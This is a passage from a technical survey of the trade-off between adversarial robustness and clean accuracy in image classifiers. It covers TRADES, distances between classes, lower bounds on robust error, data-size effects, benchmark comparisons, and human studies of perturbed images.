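robust accuracy ≤ pδ/(1 − p)

To see why, consider inputs whose strong feature is 1 and whose weak features follow the distribution for the label −1. Two kinds of example produce such inputs:

- unperturbed examples with label −1 and a wrong strong feature, which make up 5% of that class
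- perturbed examples with label 1 and a correct strong feature, which make up 95% of that class.

A classifier cannot tell these unperturbed and perturbed examples apart. Answering −1 is right for the unperturbed examples and wrong for the perturbed ones, which are 19 times as common. Each percentage point of clean accuracy that a classifier gives up on such inputs can therefore add at most 19 points of robust accuracy. The trade-off is much worse for perturbed examples with a wrong strong feature, because getting them right lowers clean accuracy by 19 times as much as it raises robust accuracy.

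A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. The limit rises to 76% at 96% clean accuracy, and to 95% at 95% clean accuracy. A classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches the 95% limit, with the same accuracy with or without perturbations. More training data cannot remove the trade-off, because the limit applies even to a classifier built with exact knowledge of the distribution.

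Unlike in the usual image setting, the attacker's budget in this model is large enough to make the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. In the example, someone who knew the distributions and saw only a typical perturbed input would favour the wrong label by more than a million to one. The attack succeeds only because the original label still counts as correct. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, object that researchers normally study perturbations too small to change the best answer.

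Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because people ignore fragile patterns that networks use. They also looked for behaviour like the model's in linear classifiers that tell the digit 5 from the digit 7. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one ignored pixels below a certain correlation. Ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier. Adding the weaker pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy, as in the model.

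### TRADES

A developer who faces a trade-off has to decide how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, built this choice into the training loss of TRADES. They start by splitting the robust error into two parts:

robust error = ordinary error + boundary error

Ordinary error is the share of unmodified inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. Robust error is the sum of the two. If a classifier mislabels one of five inputs, and three of the others lie within ε of the boundary, then the ordinary error is 20%, the boundary error is 60% and the robust error is 80%.

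Reducing one part can increase the other. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true label alternates between strips of width ε. A perfect classifier has no ordinary error, but every input is within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same label has no boundary at all, and both its ordinary error and its robust error are 50%. (Here too, the perturbations cross true class borders.)

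Neither kind of error can guide gradient descent directly, so TRADES minimises a smooth substitute for their sum:

loss(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max loss(f(x), f(x + r)), where the maximum is over all r with ‖r‖ ≤ ε

Here f(x) stands for the network's class probabilities. The first term rewards correct answers on unmodified images. The second penalises any difference between the outputs for the original and perturbed images, which pushes the boundary away from the data. The min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues instead compares the perturbed output with the true label, so it has no separate weight for clean accuracy. TRADES finds r with PGD, starting from a tiny random perturbation because the second term has zero gradient at the original image.

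Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different values of the weight 1/λ. They measured robust accuracy with a 20-step attack at a budget of 0.031, about 8/255:

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Ordinary error | Boundary error | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 8.7% | 64.8% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 13.0% | 42.3% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 18.3% | 31.1% | 50.6% |

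Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.2 points. Raising it further, from 1 to 5, lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points but adds only 5.9 points of robust accuracy. The attack may miss some perturbations, so the true boundary errors could be higher. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, clean accuracy varied by only a quarter of a point across the whole range of weights.

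Other training methods give different combinations of clean and robust accuracy. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trains on a range of budgets and reports 92.08% clean accuracy and 43.45% accuracy at 8/255 for a ResNet-18. Including unperturbed images more often raised both figures, to 92.77% and 44.85%. The results in the table therefore describe one training method, not the best trade-off possible with the data.

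*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) builds on the result that adversarial training is equivalent to ordinary training plus a penalty on the amount of decision boundary near the data. A shorter boundary lowers this penalty, so a classifier may smooth away real detail in the border between two classes.

### Distances between classes

If no two inputs from different classes are within 2ε of each other, a perfect classifier can withstand every perturbation smaller than ε. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured these distances in four image collections. SVHN consists of photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet groups some of the ImageNet classes into broader ones. The table gives the smallest ℓ∞ distances between images with different labels:

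| Dataset | Between training images | Between test and training images | Twice the usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.062 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.062 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.01 |

All the distances are more than twice the budget. Yang and colleagues got these results after removing a few faulty training images. In SVHN, they removed three of 73,257, including a picture that appeared twice with different labels.

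This separation makes a robust classifier possible, as in the theorem of Pal and colleagues. Yang and colleagues constructed one that assigns each input to the class with the closest member, so it withstands any perturbation shorter than half the gap between the classes. For the CIFAR-10 training images, half the gap is 0.106, or 27/255.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. They point out that their image classes are separated, whereas the Gaussian distributions in the model of Tsipras and colleagues overlap.

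But measuring a sample cannot show whether the underlying distributions overlap, because in high dimensions noise alone can keep sampled points far apart. In the example with 10,000 weak features, random noise would almost certainly put every pair among 60,000 sampled inputs more than 4 apart in the ℓ∞ norm. The threshold in Yang and colleagues' test is twice the attacker's budget, and this distance is over 30 times that. The sample would therefore easily pass, even though the trade-off is provable for this distribution.

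Building this classifier also requires knowing every member of each class. With only the training images, it becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier, and a new cat picture may be closer to a training picture of a dog than to any training picture of a cat. The measurements show that nearby images in these datasets do not force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee perfect accuracy and robustness on the full distribution. People still recognise photographs after small perturbations, which is better evidence that an accurate and robust classifier exists for photographs.

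### The least possible robust error

When some images from different classes are close together, it is possible to calculate how many errors they force. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, did this for two classes. If a cat picture and a dog picture are at most 2ε apart, an attacker can turn both into the same picture halfway between them. Any label for that picture is wrong for one of the two originals. The calculation goes as follows:

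1. Take k images from each class.
2. Link every two images from different classes that are at most 2ε apart.
3. Choose as many links as possible without using any image twice.
4. If there are m chosen links, the least possible robust error is m/2k.

Suppose there are three cats and three dogs, and one cat is close to all three dogs while the other cats are close to none. The three close pairs all share that cat, so a matching can include only one of them. A classifier can misclassify that cat and get the other five pictures right, so the lowest possible error is one in six. The general version for distributions uses optimal transport, the theory of how to match one distribution to another with the smallest total penalty. The penalty for matching two inputs is 0 if an attacker can make them identical and 1 otherwise.

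Bhagoji and colleagues applied this to 2,000 images from each of two classes in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a collection of clothing images, using the ℓ2 norm. The perturbation budget needed to reduce every classifier to guessing was much larger on CIFAR-10 than on the other two collections, so its two classes were the farthest apart. Yet adversarial training stopped working at a budget of about 1.5 on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.8 on MNIST and 4.8 on the clothing images. The distance between these classes therefore does not explain why CIFAR-10 is harder.

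In the ℓ∞ norm, the classes were so far apart that the bounds were of little interest, which agrees with the measurements of Yang and colleagues. The calculation shares a weakness with those measurements because both use samples, and a sample tends to give a lower error than the full distribution. For a sample from the 10,000-feature example, the lowest possible error would be zero.

Assuming a particular distribution avoids the sampling problem. Bhagoji and colleagues solved the case of two Gaussian classes with opposite means exactly. Suppose every feature has variance 1. One feature has a mean of 2 or −2, depending on the class, and 400 others have a mean of 0.1 or −0.1. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, an attacker can erase all the information in the 400 weak features. The best classifier for unperturbed inputs and the best one for perturbed inputs then have these error rates:

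| Classifier | Error on unperturbed inputs | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Uses all features | 0.2% | 9.0% |
| Uses only the strong feature | 2.3% | 2.9% |

No classifier has both a 0.2% error on unperturbed inputs and a 2.9% error under attack. The trade-off arises because the ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change all the features at once, while the noise in the data is equally likely to change any feature by a large amount. If the changes allowed to the attacker had the same shape as the noise, a single classifier would be best at every budget. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) extends these methods and derives explicit bounds from the geometry of each class.

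### Trade-offs caused by limited data

Even when an accurate and robust classifier exists, adversarial training can lower accuracy on unperturbed inputs because the training set is too small. Raghunathan and colleagues showed this with an example in which the correct function is a staircase. Almost all inputs are whole numbers, and the correct output is the nearest whole number, so a small perturbation, such as from 3 to 3.1, doesn't change it. With few training points, ordinary training finds a straight line, which is right on almost every input. Robust training has to make the curve flat around each training point, and the resulting curve fits badly where there are no training points. On unperturbed inputs, the robust curve was worse than the ordinary one with 40 training examples but better with 25,000.

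*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) gives an even simpler case, using linear rules that fit the training data with the smallest possible weights. Suppose the correct output is x₁, and the only training input is (0, 0, 1), with output 0. The smallest weights that fit are all zero. Now add the input (1, 1, 0), with its correct output of 1, to stand in for a perturbed training example. The smallest weights that fit become (½, ½, 0), which wrongly give x₂ some influence.

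If x₁ and x₂ vary independently around zero, with variances of 1 and 10, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.75, even though the added information is correct. Adding the point (1, 0, 0) with its correct output would reduce the error to zero, so the error rises because there is too little data to separate the effects of x₁ and x₂.

CIFAR-10 results fit this explanation. Raghunathan and colleagues report that an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one both labelled all their training images correctly, the second even under attack, but their clean test accuracies were 95.2% and 87.3% respectively. Nakkiran had suggested that accuracy falls because the available classifiers are too simple to be both accurate and robust. Raghunathan and colleagues consider this unlikely for networks that can fit perturbed training images perfectly. Their result does not exclude Nakkiran's explanation,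 though, because fitting 50,000 training images is easier than representing the right boundary everywhere.

If limited data cause the gap in clean accuracy, the gap should shrink as the training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues found this on CIFAR-10. Tsipras and colleagues had earlier found the opposite, most clearly on MNIST, where adversarial training raised clean accuracy with few images but lowered it with the full training set. Raghunathan and colleagues found that it raised clean accuracy on MNIST at every training-set size they tried, and they attribute the difference to how the networks were initialised. They also describe a theoretical study by Min and others in which the effect of adding data depends on the strength of the perturbations. If perturbations are weak, the gap grows at first and then shrinks to nothing, but if they are strong, it persists even with unlimited data.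 Experiments that use different ranges of training-set size could therefore find opposite trends.

Yang and colleagues also found a much larger gap between training and test accuracy after adversarial training than after ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, the gap in clean accuracy was 16.3 points for an adversarially trained network and 6.2 for an ordinary one. The adversarially trained network's gap in accuracy under attack was 49.9 points. They tried to reduce these gaps with dropout. On SVHN, dropout raised one TRADES network's clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. This removed about half of the difference in clean accuracy between that network and the best ordinary network, which reached 96.7%. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised the clean accuracy of TRADES networks by less than a point, to at most 86.4%, compared with 93.9% for ordinary training.

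*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also concludes that the main difficulty is learning robust classifiers that work on new data, and that the number of training images matters a lot.

Unlabelled images can supply some of the missing information. In robust self-training, an ordinary network labels extra images, and a second network then trains adversarially on both the original images and the new ones. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, in linear regression without noise and with unlimited unlabelled data, this method never increases the error on unperturbed inputs. They also tested it on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 extra images, measuring robust accuracy with a 20-step attack at 8/255:

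| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, with extra images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial (PGD), with extra images | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, with extra images | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The extra images improved the PGD network's standard and robust accuracy. They also helped ordinary training, so the PGD network's standard accuracy of 91.8% should be compared with the 96.4% that ordinary training reached with the same images. The gap fell from 7.9 points to 4.6. Any claim that far more data would close it is still an extrapolation.

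The trade-off also depends on the type of perturbation. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks to withstand rotations and shifts instead of small changes to every pixel, clean accuracy rose slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%. With extra images, it reached 95.8%.

### The gap in published models

In the VanillaBench survey of July 2026, Bunzel also compared robust networks with ordinary ones. For nearly all of the 186 robust models, which come from RobustBench, Bunzel looked up the clean accuracy of an ordinary network with the same architecture. Where no published figure existed, a related architecture stood in, as when a WideResNet-40-8 replaced the much larger WideResNet-70-16. These substitutes account for 94 of the 184 matches. The average losses in clean accuracy, in percentage points, were:

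| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Loss, all matches | Loss, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 | 14.0 |

The substitutes make little difference except on CIFAR-100, where only ten matches are exact. A few robust models were more accurate than their matched ordinary network, but by no more than 0.4 points. Average losses in accuracy are much larger, from 7.7 to 29.5 points, when robust models are compared with the best ordinary model of any design, but these losses also include the effect of the robust models' weaker architectures.

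Even the exact matches do not isolate the effect of adversarial training. The ordinary accuracies come from published papers and model collections with different training procedures. About a quarter of the CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ group used additional training data, which would make the loss look smaller if their ordinary counterparts had none. On the other hand, RobustBench ranks models by robust accuracy, so developers have a reason to accept a larger loss of clean accuracy than necessary.

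The comparison shows how much clean accuracy published models have lost in exchange for robustness, but not the smallest loss possible. The average clean accuracy of new robust models in the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ group rose from 84.6% in 2020 to 93.2% in 2023, then fell to 91.4% in 2024. On ImageNet, it rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024. Better architectures and additional data contributed to these gains, so the gains can't be attributed to progress in adversarial training alone.

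## Human judgments of which labels are wrong

Robust accuracy counts a prediction as wrong when it differs from the label of the original picture. This is fair only if the perturbation has not changed what the picture shows, and experiments with people are the main way to check that.

### When the budget reaches past the true border

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines ε*(x) as the size of the smallest change to x that changes its true label. If a classifier keeps the same label for every change up to a limit larger than ε*(x), it must mislabel some of the changed pictures, because their true label is different. A limit below ε*(x) avoids this, but the classifier may then mislabel pictures with larger changes that a person would barely notice.

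One example starts with an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch. Replacing the bird with a pineapple is a change of ℓ2 length 19, and random noise of the same length is imperceptible. A classifier that labels the original photograph correctly and keeps that label under every change of length 19 must therefore label the pineapple a goldfinch. The same problem affects any collection of photographs with small objects, since covering a small object takes only a small ℓ2 change.

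A better measure of distance would solve the problem if it always put pictures with the same true label closer together than pictures with different labels. But Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because anyone with such a measure could label a new picture correctly by copying the label of the nearest known picture.

### Changes that people notice and classifiers ignore

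In an invariance-based adversarial example, the true label changes but the prediction stays the same. This happens to the 9.9 kg parcel described earlier when an extra 0.1 kg makes it heavy but the classifier still labels it light.

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea with a network that can run backwards and rebuild a picture exactly from its final values. A thousand of these values are the logits for the ImageNet classes, and the rest do not affect the prediction. Jacobsen and colleagues combined the logits of one photograph with the remaining values of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first. A gradient search produced nearly the same result with an ordinary ResNet-152.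 These changes could be of any size, so they do not show that a network's prediction stays the same under small changes of content.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, explain how robustness can make a classifier ignore changes that alter the correct label. A digit classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white withstands most ℓ∞ changes below 0.5. But rounding also erases a grey stroke of brightness 0.49 on a black background, which a person can plainly see. Such strokes can turn a 1 into a 4 without changing the prediction.

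Tramèr and colleagues tested how often this happens on MNIST within the budgets that researchers use. For each of 100 test digits, their program searched for the closest training digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and then changed the test digit towards it. Forty people labelled the results, mixed with unmodified digits. The second column of the table gives the share of digits for which at least 70% of people agreed on a new label. The last two columns cover only digits whose most common human label had changed, and give the share for which each network agreed with people:

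| Change to the digit | New label for people | Ordinary network agrees | Adversarially trained network (ℓ∞, 0.3) agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 of the 784 pixels | 55% | 80% | 56% |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% |

The 0.3 row is the fairest test of the adversarially trained network, because the other two kinds of change go beyond what its training covered. Few digits changed label at 0.3, so the 0% is rough. But when Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks with budgets from 0 to 0.4, agreement with people fell as the budget rose.

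The program also missed many possible label changes. When one of the researchers edited digits by hand, people gave a new label to 26% of them at a limit of 0.3 and to 88% at 0.4.

Certificates do not prevent these errors, because they guarantee only that a prediction stays the same within the budget, even if the perturbation changes which digit people see. One network had a proven accuracy of at least 87% on the test set at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4. On the program's 100 digits at that budget, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. It agreed with people on 12% of the hand-edited digits.

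These results also show that the distances between images in a dataset can overstate the distances between the true classes. The gap that Yang and colleagues measured between MNIST classes would allow a classifier to be robust to ℓ∞ perturbations of up to about 0.37, but changes of 0.3 are enough to change the correct label of at least a fifth of the digits. The measured gap is too wide because MNIST contains few images that lie between two digits.

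A network can be too robust and still score well on the test set by relying on features such as the number of bright pixels in a digit, an example from Tramèr and colleagues. In MNIST, this count is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, and it remains one after ℓ∞ changes of 0.4, but it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Training on rotated and shifted digits made robust networks agree with people more often, though still less often than an ordinary network did.

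### Too near in one direction and too far in another

A decision boundary can be too near an input in one direction and too far from it in another, and the distance to the boundary can show only the first fault. Suppose the true label depends only on whether x₁ is positive, but a classifier uses the sign of the score x₁ + 10x₂, as in Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary. From the point (1, 0), a step of about 0.1, mostly in the negative x₂ direction, changes the prediction but not the true label. Moving from (1, 0) to (−0.1, 0.2) changes the true label, but the score is still positive, at 1.9, so the prediction stays the same.

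For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which ℓ∞ changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people, and note that some defences are designed to withstand changes of 32/255. Changes within the usual limit of 8/255 are much less likely to alter an image's correct label, although the small human test by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that they do so for some images.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) looks for much larger changes to an image that do not change the prediction. The search lowers the loss for the correct label while keeping the image at least a set distance from the original. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 still predicted the original label with almost full confidence at an ℓ2 distance of 16, or a typical change of 0.29 per colour value. An adversarially trained network with 45% robust accuracy did the same.

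In a pilot test with five people, about three of 35 answers were correct at distances of 12 and 16, compared with 85% on clean images. People did about as badly with random noise of the same length. At 16 they mostly chose "cannot tell", which was not an option for the network. These pictures lost their label without gaining a new one, so they are not invariance-based adversarial examples in Tramèr and colleagues' sense. They do show that a network can classify pictures with very high confidence when people can't recognise them.

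### Do perturbations made for machines affect people?

If small perturbations also changed people's answers, the original label would be a less reliable standard for deciding which labels are wrong. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 38 people. The perturbations had a size of 32/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and fooled ten networks at once, each with an added layer that imitates the eye's blurring. People saw a picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns, and chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

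As a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned the perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture. The flipped perturbation has the same size and texture but hardly affects networks. People made more errors with the upright perturbation, by about 4 to 9 percentage points according to a reanalysis in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023).

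Some of this increase could come from perturbations hiding important parts of the picture. To test this, Elsayed and colleagues also showed pictures for which both answers were wrong, such as an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" when the choice was between "cat" and "dog". With a slightly larger perturbation of 40/255, people chose the targeted class more often than chance for all three pairs of classes, which hidden detail alone would not explain.

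Elsayed and colleagues argue that they fooled people without changing the true label, because people with unlimited time generally still saw the original class. Veerabadran and colleagues later ran the cat and dog test without a time limit. The error rate was 13.5% with the adversarial perturbation and 8.9% with the control, so the perturbation still had some effect.

Veerabadran and colleagues also tested much smaller perturbations, of 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255, again without a time limit. They showed two altered versions of the same picture side by side and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. Each of three experiments had almost 400 participants:

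- In the first, one version pushed networks towards the picture's true class and the other pushed them away from it.
- In the second, one version pushed networks towards a wrong class, and the other had the same perturbation flipped left to right.
- In the third, the two versions pushed networks towards two different wrong classes.

Across the four perturbation sizes, people chose the version that the networks favoured about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. The third experiment is the most convincing, because people's choices between the same two pictures depended on which class the question named. A difference in sharpness or visible damage would not produce this. In that experiment, at a perturbation size of 2/255, people made the predicted choice in 52% of trials, while a network not used to make the perturbations did so in 85.3%.

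People can have a preference of this kind without having a decision boundary within 2/255 of the picture. Someone can find one picture of an omelette slightly more cat-like than another and still call both omelettes. People made relatively few errors even at 16/255 when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to classify single pictures. This is like a perturbation that shifts a network's scores slightly but rarely changes its top label.

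### Perturbations from robust networks

Perturbations made with adversarially trained networks have a far larger effect on human judgments. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) altered photographs using ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50. The 119 participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal.

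Perturbations with an ℓ2 budget of 30, made using a robust network trained at a budget of 3, led people to choose a label other than the original about 90% of the time. Perturbations from an ordinary network had almost no effect. When perturbations from the robust network targeted a particular wrong animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. Blending in a real photograph of the target animal, within the same budget, did not have this effect.

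A perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 30 is small compared with the distance between typical ImageNet photographs, which is about 130, but it is large for an adversarial attack. Changing every value in a photograph by 4/255, the usual ℓ∞ limit for ImageNet, gives an ℓ2 length of only about 6. Changing people's answers also took about twice the perturbation needed to change a separately trained robust network's answers at the same rate.

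When a perturbation changes a person's answer, its size is an upper bound on the distance to that person's decision boundary, just as it is for a successful attack on a network. These bounds are probably loose, because nobody can compute gradients through a human brain, so the perturbations had to transfer from a network. Perturbations made for ordinary networks fail to change people's answers, but this doesn't prove that people are robust to every perturbation of that size.

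Gaziv and colleagues describe the changed answers as disruptions of human perception. But if the true label is whatever people see, many of these perturbations changed the true label, and a network that gave the new label was correct. Viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference, so very brief viewing does not explain the changed answers. Asking people to label the same pictures with no time limit would help decide whether the perturbations disrupted perception or changed the true label.

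People can sometimes guess which wrong label a machine will give an image, even when they wouldn't choose that label themselves. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), Zhou and Firestone report that people could anticipate the labels machines gave to many kinds of adversarial image. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) that the agreement was weak, partly reflected educated guesses based on colour and the small set of answer choices, and fell to near chance when they controlled for such factors.

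### Pictures on which robust classifiers disagree

Gaziv and colleagues' results suggest that robust networks are sensitive to some of the same image changes as people, but do not show that the category boundaries of the two are in the same places. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) reports that people and other networks only partly share a robust ResNet-50's insensitivity to certain changes.

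Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They used an image generator to search for pictures that two classifiers confidently labelled differently, for example one as a lion and the other as a race car. The classifiers came from a set of four ImageNet models with adversarial training at 4/255. The search needed no gradients, so gradient masking could not affect it. It produced 1,008 pictures, divided equally among the six pairs of classifiers. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judgments for each picture.

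Each of the four classifiers matched people's answers between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on pictures made so that it and another classifier would disagree. The average had to be about 50% because the two classifiers always gave opposite labels and people had to choose one of them, so every answer agreed with exactly one classifier. Four excellent classifiers would also have averaged 50% on pictures selected this way.

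The individual scores could still have differed. Reznik and colleagues calculated that a classifier with the same category preferences as people would have scored about 85% to 88%, which would have left the other three with an average of about 38%. The actual scores show that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others, but they don't measure how far all four are from people.

The better evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They could have agreed with people on every picture, but on average they agreed with an individual person only 67.3% of the time (range 60.7% to 73.2%). Two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time, so ambiguous pictures explain only part of the disagreement. The original four classifiers agreed with people about as often as the 17 did, 64.6% to 72.0% of the time, on pictures designed to make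 other pairs of classifiers disagree.

The 14-point gap probably overstates the disagreement on ordinary photographs, because the study used only pictures on which two robust networks disagreed, and similar networks may make the same mistakes. The study included no ordinary networks, so it cannot show whether adversarial training brings category boundaries closer to people's. Reznik and colleagues cite earlier work on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in which people tended to agree with robust networks over ordinary ones.

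Reznik and colleagues found no significant link between the 17 classifiers' robust accuracy and their agreement with people, though 17 is a small sample for detecting one. Robust accuracy measures whether labels stay the same under small changes to real photographs. The generated pictures test where the boundaries lie, rather than how close the boundaries are to a given input, because the pictures are not small perturbations of any image. A network could keep its label under every perturbation of up to 4/255 to every photograph and still divide the space between photographs differently from people.
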